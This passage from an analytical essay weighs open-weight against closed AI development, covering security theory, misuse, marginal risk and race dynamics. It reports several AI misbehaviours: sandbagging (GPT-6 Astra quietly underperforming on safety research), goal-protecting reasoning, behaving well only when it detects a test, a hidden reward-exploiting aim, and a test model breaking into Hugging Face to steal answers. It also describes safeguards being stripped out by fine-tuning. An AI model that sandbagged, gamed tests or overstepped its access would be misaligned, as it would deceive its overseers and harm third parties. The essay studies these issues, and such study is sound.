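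MIRI accepted that no proof could give complete certainty, but wanted proofs because they give more confidence than testing alone. *Provably safe systems* (2023) extends this goal to neural networks. It argues that interpretability research can turn what a network has learned into formal statements that people can reason about, though nobody has done this for a frontier model.

MIRI also gives an example of the mistaken proofs that Hibbard hoped open publication would expose. In 2007 a team of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof that it was secure, and in 2009 another team broke the scheme and exposed an error in the proof. Computer proof checkers can now catch such errors without a crowd of readers, but they cannot verify that the formal definition of friendliness captures what people care about. A wide readership should help with that question, since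 it is partly about values.

### Raymond's rule and Anderson's model

Without a proof, the argument for open development depends on how well people find flaws by looking. Its usual slogan comes from the American programmer Eric Raymond: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Goertzel and Pitt apply this to AGI, arguing that closed projects struggle to get as much criticism as a public codebase attracts, and that outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in a design they cannot see.

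But attackers have eyes too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under standard assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from a large program with many bugs, some easy to trigger and some hard. The chance that bug *i* is still undiscovered after *t* hours of testing is *e* raised to the power −*E*ᵢ*t*, where *E*ᵢ measures how easily the bug shows itself. Testers find the easy bugs first, and the harder ones remain. When he adds up the remaining bugs, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is roughly

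*K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten thousand hours of testing therefore buys something like ten thousand hours between failures.

Suppose each bug is λ times harder to find without the source code. For testers without the code, *t* hours of testing are then equivalent to only *t*/λ hours with it, which leaves more bugs in the program. Attackers without the code also take λ times as long to find each bug, so the two factors cancel. The table gives the results for *K* = 1, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5.

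| Who has the source code | Effective hours of testing | Attacker's chance of success per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Attackers only, after a theft | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Companies that keep their code secret hope to be in the third row. Anderson replied that a few dozen insiders test a big commercial product first, and then tens of thousands of outsiders do far more testing without the code. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' testing would soon outweigh the insiders' head start, and the product would end up in the second row.

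The cancellation requires that bugs be numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one at once. Anderson meant the theorem to direct attention to cases where these conditions fail, which can favour either open or closed systems. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers *K*. Hostile testers find more bugs than evaluators paid by the vendor, which favours whichever system attracts them. Fixes also arrive late. IBM used to repair a mainframe bug only after the eighth report. Obscurity can hide a whole family of related flaws. For some 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found so many more that the technology became largely useless.

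### Heartbleed, xz and the comparative record

In Anderson's formula, *t* counts hours of actual testing, so making code public does not increase *t* unless people test it. Heartbleed, for example, was a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One OpenSSL feature let a computer ask another to repeat a short message. The code did not check the message's stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw reached users in March 2012. Anyone could read the faulty code, but nobody reported the bug until 2014, when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time.

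The flaw in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, was planted deliberately. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in late 2021, and about a year later the tired volunteer who ran the project was sharing control of it with them. In early 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, inside binary test files that no human reads. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but missing from the public code repository. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He caught the backdoor before it reached the main stable versions of Linux. The project's openness gave the attacker a way in, but it also let Freund, who had no role in the project, find the backdoor. Neither case supports Raymond's rule well,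 since both discoveries depended on a very few people who happened to look.

Wider comparisons have not clearly favored open or closed software. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users and so, by his formula, should have been that much more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. In 2009 Guido Schryen compared eight open and nine closed packages and found no significant difference in how severe their published flaws were. In half of his comparisons people reported flaws in the open packages at shorter intervals, but counts of published flaws cannot show whether the open code was worse or more people were searching it.

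### What outsiders have found in open-weight models

Examiners learn about a neural network mainly by running it, probing its internals and altering it, because reading it reveals little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

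In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines and asked it to write computer code. Some prompts included details that had nothing to do with the task. Without such details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27 per cent did. Because CrowdStrike had the model's weights, it knew that the fault was in the model. If it had run a similar test through DeepSeek's own service, it could not have told whether the fault lay in the model or in filters the company had placed around it.

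Open weights can also help people find the cause of a fault they already know about. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train its closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, a failure the team named emergent misalignment. That summer Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others reproduced it in small open-weight Qwen models trained on material such as bad medical advice, and got malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Because they had the weights, they could look inside the models for the cause. They found a single pattern of internal activity associated with the bad answers, and when they subtracted it, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, even in copies trained on different material.

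Anthropic tested the value of access more directly in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. The experiment was small, and it did not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out.

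Some findings about open models did not require access to the weights. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. The evidence is text the model writes before it answers, which a developer could show outsiders through a service. With open weights, the developer cannot withhold this text, because anyone who runs the model sees everything it writes. To test whether such reasoning actually protects a goal, researchers would have to train the model further, which would require the weights or a generous fine-tuning service.

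Developers also find serious faults in closed models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI's staff first noticed the model abandoning working solutions. They also found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but could not identify the exact cause.

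An outsider with only the finished weights could have measured the gap, but seeing it grow requires saved versions of the model from different points in training. Among recent releases, K2-Horizon includes those versions and Kimi K3 does not. A closed developer can therefore know more about its model than the whole public knows about an open-weight one. The public learned of the fault in Astra because OpenAI chose to publish it, and outsiders cannot know how many faults closed developers have found and not disclosed.

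### Finding a fault and repairing it

Anderson's equivalence assumes that flaws are fixed as soon as they are found, which is far from true of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who kept the old one can still use it.

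Many developers build their products by fine-tuning a few popular base models, and Tse and colleagues warn that a bias, a security weakness or an ability to game monitoring in a base model can carry over into all of them. A fix reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it. Fine-tuning may also introduce new faults, since even harmless training data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, so examining the base model is not enough to show that the models built from it are safe. A proof of friendliness would not solve this problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument that someone could alter a program its makers had proved safe and irreversibly distribute the altered copy, to which the proof would no longer apply.

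Even a developer in full control may not know how to repair a model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers find it hard to remove knowledge a model has absorbed in training. Leaving material out of the training data works better for broad technical subjects than for simple dispositions such as toxicity, and friendliness is closer to a disposition. The experiment in which Turner and Soligo's group subtracted a pattern is encouraging, but they had created the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

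The owner of a downloaded copy can at least try a repair without waiting for the developer, or refuse an update that makes the model worse. This gives a skilled organisation real independence, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know the fault exists.

Openness therefore helps more with finding faults than with repairing them. Hibbard was writing about a design, which people could criticise and correct before anyone built the machine. His argument fits present models best if the developer publishes the training plan, data and scoring rules in advance, and lets outside testers work on the weights before general release. Casper and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give partial access first and change their plans according to what they learn. After release, finding a flaw may help attackers more than it helps users who never install the corrected version.

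### Examiners less clever than the machine

Raymond's rule assumes that, given enough readers, the problem will be obvious to one of them. A superintelligent machine might have flaws that are obvious to no human, and adding more readers would not help with those. Jilk's list of forbidden methods of killing illustrates the difficulty, because even if people tried to include every method, a machine with a reason to kill might find one they had left out.

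Concealment is a worse problem. In Anderson's formula, testing is a random sample of use, so every bug eventually appears. But if a machine recognises tests and behaves well in them, as the Volkswagen software did, more testing won't reveal the fault, though it can still appear in use. Researchers with access to a model's weights can partly address this by interfering with its ability to recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of such recognition in its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model behaved somewhat worse. With open weights, anyone could run that check. But examiners must be able to identify the right signals, and researchers have shown this only in systems that do not surpass people in general.

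AI could supply far more examiners, and cleverer ones. In July 2025 Anthropic set AI agents to work on its model with the hidden aim. A single agent identified the aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. This gives some support to Raymond's rule when the examiners are AIs. Today's agents are much stronger, but attackers can use them too, and the best are closed models whose owners decide who may use them and for what.

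AI examiners may also be unreliable. GPT-6 Astra did poor safety research without saying so, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the problem. An AI examiner would do the same kind of work. An examiner fine-tuned from the same base model as the machine it examines may also miss the same errors.

If an AI examining another AI reports a fault and supplies the input that triggers it, a person can run that input and check the result without trusting the examiner, even if she could never have found the fault herself. She can't check a report of no faults this way. One honest and capable examiner among many is therefore enough to expose a fault, as long as people can understand its demonstration. The developer of a closed model chooses who examines it, whereas anyone with enough hardware can have an AI examine a published model. This is a better argument for openness than the number of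 people who can inspect the model, but it depends on capable examiners from independent sources, and the first superintelligent AI might have no equal to examine it.

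## Misuse of published systems

Searching for flaws works best when the people who download a system want it to behave well. Hibbard conceded that some would not. Scott Alexander based his 2015 case against openness on this risk, calling the malicious builder "Dr. Evil" and the careless one "Dr. Amoral".

With present models, the objection is mostly that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban users, and correct or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies of a published model that other people hold. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to comply again.

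Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Tse and colleagues found that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user can make.

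Open-weight models often pass through many hands, and anyone along the way can hide harmful behaviour in a copy. An organisation that installs the copy without checking it unknowingly passes the fault on to its customers. Casper and colleagues point out that such long chains make it hard to decide who is responsible.

Attackers also misuse closed models, sometimes by tricking them into answering or by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. The objection to publishing a model therefore depends on how much harm publication adds.

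### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A simple way to estimate it is to calculate the expected damage per year with and without the release, then subtract. The expected damage is the number of attacks in a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the average damage from a successful attack.

Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 company networks a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With existing tools, including older open-weight models, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, costing victims $20 million a year. A new open-weight model raises the success rate to 2.5 per cent and the cost to $25 million, so its marginal risk is $5 million a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how much an estimate of a model's risk depends on what the model is compared with.

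| Assumption | Yearly harm without the release | Yearly harm with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already have older open-weight models | $20 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| There are no other open-weight models, and only 1 per cent of attacks succeed without the release | $10 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| The release also prompts 500 more attacks | $20 million | $37.5 million | $17.5 million |
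| Defenders use the new model too, and stop a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded | $20 million | $20 million | None |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons can mislead because analysts rarely agree on the baseline. Developers usually use the first row, which hides gradual increases. If ten successive releases each add half a percentage point to the success rate, each has a marginal risk of only $5 million a year, but together they raise the yearly harm from $10 million to $60 million. A developer can also argue that a rival would publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, which would cut the harm caused by the developer's own release to $2.5 million in total. If every developer reasons this way, nobody takes responsibility for the increase.

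Rare catastrophes are harder to handle. Suppose ten groups in a decade try to start a pandemic that would kill a million people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 a decade. No test can measure probabilities that small, and most decades would pass without such a pandemic, so experience would not reveal the increase either.

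### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Testing a model as released gives only a lower bound on what its worst modified version could do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of compute but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving general ability. They then trained versions of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

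| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one test and worse on OpenAI's others; about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Worse on every test |
| Open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking) | Generally the best, often by a small margin; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing on SecureBio's tests | Not compared |

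The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged that model to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, but would not advance the frontier much. They warned developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk, because small increases could still add up to a dangerous level.

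The rival open-weight models had not received the same special training, so the results probably understate what those models could do and overstate how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack, and the training sets were small.

Training the models to hack hardly helped. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. If attackers are limited by a model's general ability, improving that ability for ordinary customers will also make the model better at hacking. The 2026 results support this.

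### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer could try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but this made no visible difference to its biology scores. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered far more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In some versions, a small model then checked the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, and filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

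The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models scored far lower on questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and on one type of question they did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. The team then trained the filtered models on the missing material. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken the protection, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

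Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that a user supplied with the question. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information. Attempts to teach the models false information about dangerous biology did not improve protection and often weakened it.

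This evidence is weaker for attackers with more computing power. O'Brien's team used two chips for about 17 hours in each attempt to retrain a model, far less computing than the attacker in OpenAI's tests had. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as their models, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research institute GovAI, argues that omitting data slows attackers down without blocking them. Researchers have partly restored the abilities that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, had tried to keep out of it. This used to take specialist skill, but AI coding assistants now supply some of it.

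Filtering may work less well against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It would probably also fail with a superintelligent machine, which could work out much of the omitted knowledge for itself, as human scientists once did.

### Tests in 2026

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed an entire simulated attack less than a year after every model in OpenAI's tests scored zero on simulated networks without hints. CAISI and AISI ran it on the 32-step attack that AISI had used to measure the capability lag. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them finished in six and seven of ten attempts, respectively. CAISI and AISI also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models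 gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. These conditions matter because current AI attacks are fairly easy to notice. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a March 2026 report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none eighteen months earlier, and added that their activity tends to be noisy. A small clinic might miss an attack that a bank's security team would probably notice.

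Attacks are also cheap. AISI calculated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts does not need a high success rate, although every easily detected attempt gives defenders another chance to respond.

For biology, recent studies have measured whether open-weight models refuse dangerous requests more than how much the models could help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 requests written by specialists. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous requests, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimated that closed models were about four months ahead in ability, and concluded that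 even closed models' strongest safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that rarely refuses.

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, so what the model knows matters more than how often it refuses. In April 2026 the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent on SecureBio's test of practical virology troubleshooting, higher than every specialist who had taken it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, they would match that score by about the end of 2026. Answering questions well is different from growing a virus, so the score does not show how large the danger is. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer that publishes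 weights cannot rely on such safeguards.

### Better machines in better hands

Hibbard answers that benign builders and their AIs would beat the harmful ones, but this requires the benign builders to have a lead. The strongest developers of late 2026 have one, but partly because they keep their best models closed. If they published each model as soon as they finished it, attackers would have it too, and the defenders' only advantages would be their greater numbers, skill and compute.

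In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander explained that his earlier objection had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could run a leading laboratory. But building a frontier model takes enormous compute, so most people who download one can use it but cannot build a better one. That supports Hibbard's hope that the best-resourced institutions will stay ahead.

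In his 2016 reply to Alexander, Hibbard added that dangerous secret projects would need so many resources that governments could detect and stop them. This may be true of training a new frontier model. But Kimi K3 runs on a dozen or so chips, which many ordinary businesses own, so governments could not pick out a criminal's copy by looking for unusually large computers.

A better AI also needs some means of stopping a worse one. In software, it can find a weakness and fix it before an attacker exploits it. It cannot intercept a contaminated letter, and a vaccine it designed would still need trials and manufacturing.

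### The skill of attackers

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that the many existing terrorist groups had made little use of public knowledge about very dangerous technologies. Their explanation was that people who join terrorist groups are mostly not the people who can turn published knowledge into working systems. They admitted that they could not quantify this effect.

The problem with their answer is that AI may supply the missing skill. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A capable model supplies much of the first two, and some organisation if it can plan and carry out long tasks. It does not supply a laboratory, materials or patience. Even after special training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, though GPT-5.5's score suggests that this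 gap was closing by 2026.

Their answer therefore holds best where an attacker has to handle physical things. It is weaker for hacking, which takes place entirely on computers, and it fails for abuse images, which people without technical skill already make with modified open models. It also does not apply to careless users, who never intended an attack.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's answer

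Kimi K3's release led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure, since someone could breach them or they could go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect.

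Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that he opposed a ban, partly because a ban on business use would not affect criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that biology would strongly favour the attacker. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American Covid-19 vaccine programme had shown. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

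Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, computing services or products built on open models. The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. The letter's argument concerns cybersecurity, and Amodei's main counterexample is a pandemic.

Whether a capability given to everyone helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) depends largely on how quickly a defence can spread. Anderson's result that openness helps both sides equally assumed that someone repairs each flaw at once. Software comes close to this where systems update automatically, because one team can write a repair that millions of computers install. A vaccine spreads more slowly because it has to pass trials and reach people one by one. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success while a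 defender has to cover every weakness, and reports early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term.

The letter is right that defenders need strong models, but those models do not necessarily have to be published. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. This gives defenders a head start, but the company decides which of them get access.

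### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safeguards on closed models can block defenders by mistake, as happened after a break-in that July. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, found that an AI-driven attacker had entered part of its systems and collected internal credentials over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to closed frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so no credentials or attack data left the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that the blocked requests had gone to Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

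When Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion, it did not know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had come from its own model testing. Fortune reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, explains that OpenAI had switched off its safety features for a hacking test, and that the model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. He called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security.

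The case supports part of the letter's argument. A safeguard on a closed model obstructed a legitimate defender, an open-weight model solved the problem, and the danger came from a closed developer. But it is one incident, and nobody has counted how many attackers open-weight models helped over the same period, so it is weak evidence about whether these models help defenders more than attackers overall. Because GLM-5.2 handles attack commands, it would help an intruder as much as an investigator. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, which many victims lack. A closed developer could avoid obstructing defenders by giving verified security teams a less restricted version. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

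### Waiting for a first disaster

In his August 2026 essay, Alexander is neutral about open-weight models, though he doubts that people will be able to keep publishing them freely in the long run. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly once one has happened. He concludes that people worried about AI should use their limited political influence to push for early action only where waiting for a first, limited disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

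He thinks hacking does not meet it. Criminals might cause billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He expects governments to act early against bioterrorism too. In the list of non-state attacks he consulted, the median number of deaths was zero, and most classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person in a way that would kill millions. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and governments would panic at the first few deaths.

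He thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. In that case, the warning would never come. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of progress. Suppose serious attempts occur at random, once a year on average. If eighteen months separate the doubling from the thousandfold increase, the chance of at least one attempt in between is 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or 78 per cent. If the interval is six months, the chance falls to 39 per cent. If only half the attempts both do visible harm and leave evidence that AI was involved, the chance of at least one such attempt in those six months is 22 per cent. Alexander's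 reply suggests AI might also increase the number of attempts. If it triples them, that chance rises to 53 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, but if progress is fast, his warning is far from certain.

His argument also does not address models that are already public. A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but it would not recall the model that caused the disaster, and attackers could keep improving their copies. The strongest open-weight models are also mostly Chinese, so a U.S. ban alone might not stop the next release. Waiting can still be reasonable for hacking, where early losses would be limited and governments could learn from them. Bengio and colleagues call this general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work and acting late can leave society exposed. Acting late would do far more harm in the case of an engineered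 pandemic, because the damage from the first successful attack might not be limited.

### Harms that a few months' warning can reduce

AISI treats the capability lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. With a six-month lag, defenders can finish a defence that takes two months before attackers get the ability, but one that takes three years leaves people exposed for about two and a half years. The times in the table are rough judgements, except the one for pandemics, which follows Amodei.

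| Harm | Main defence | Time needed | Is a lag of four to eight months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that its makers still maintain | Find flaws with closed models, then publish and install repairs | Weeks to months | Mostly |
| Investigators locked out by safeguards | Choose and test a model to run in-house | Weeks | Yes |
| Attacks on old equipment that nobody updates | Replace it, or disconnect it from the internet | Months to disconnect, years to replace | Only for equipment that can be disconnected |
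| Synthetic abuse images | Find and prosecute the makers | No lasting defence | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Develop, make and distribute vaccines and protective equipment | Years | No |

The warning helps only people who can act on it. A large software company can use a closed model to search its code as soon as the model appears, but a small hospital may take a year to install the resulting fixes. The lag could shrink or disappear if a leading developer published its best model, as Hibbard wanted. A developer that favours openness could preserve the warning by publishing each model some months after defenders get access to it.

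To have more time to prepare for biological attacks, defenders would have to start before any model, open or closed, could give an attacker serious help. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories without knowing which virus to expect. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders more strictly, but SecureBio already tests models on designing orders that evade such screening, as part of a set of tasks on which frontier models outperform the median specialist.

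Superintelligent systems developed a few months apart might differ greatly in ability. If the defenders of computer networks had the better system, it could find and repair flaws much faster than a weaker one could exploit them. A better system would also speed up vaccine design, but factories would still need time to make billions of doses.

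## Racing, pausing and loss of control

A careful developer needs time to check that its machine is under control before using it, and it has that time only if no careless rival is close behind. Bostrom argued that publishing code and scientific results shrinks the leader's advantage. Some developers are ahead because they have better algorithms, more compute or more data. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more teams will be near the front when someone is about to build the first superintelligent machine.

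He imagined that designing, installing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the machine works. Some of this work may be impossible to do in advance because it depends on details of the finished system. A developer with a year's lead can spend the six months and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose its place to a less careful team, and perhaps any influence over what happens next. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

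A developer with a narrow lead also can't adopt safety measures that weaken its AI without giving up that lead. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could run the slow version for a while and use the time to find a control method that slows the AI less, or to negotiate a worldwide ban on the unsafe kind.

Bostrom thought openness might also speed up AI research, though only modestly. He expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help other AI research more than safety research.

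### The leader's margin and its safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build AI mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

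A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin *D* smaller than *e*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team has two options.

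1. It can overtake. To do so it must give up more than *D* of safety relative to the leader, so the best it can do is choose a level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its payoff.
2. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, *D*/*e*. If the margin *D* is at least as large as the enmity *e*, the leader can choose complete safety.

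| Leader's margin *D* | Chance of disaster when *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

If *e* = 1 and the leader's margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its safety level also falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The leader's skill and its desire to avoid a disaster have not changed, so it takes more risk only because its rival is closer.

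Armstrong and his co-authors also averaged over many possible races in which the capabilities of *n* teams are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. The average margin is then μ/(*n* + 1), and if μ is no larger than *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, the chance is 67 per cent. If publication brought in three more teams and halved μ, the formula would give 92 per cent.

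They were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a definite reason to take fewer safety precautions, while a team without that knowledge can only guess whether it needs to.

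### The assumptions behind the result

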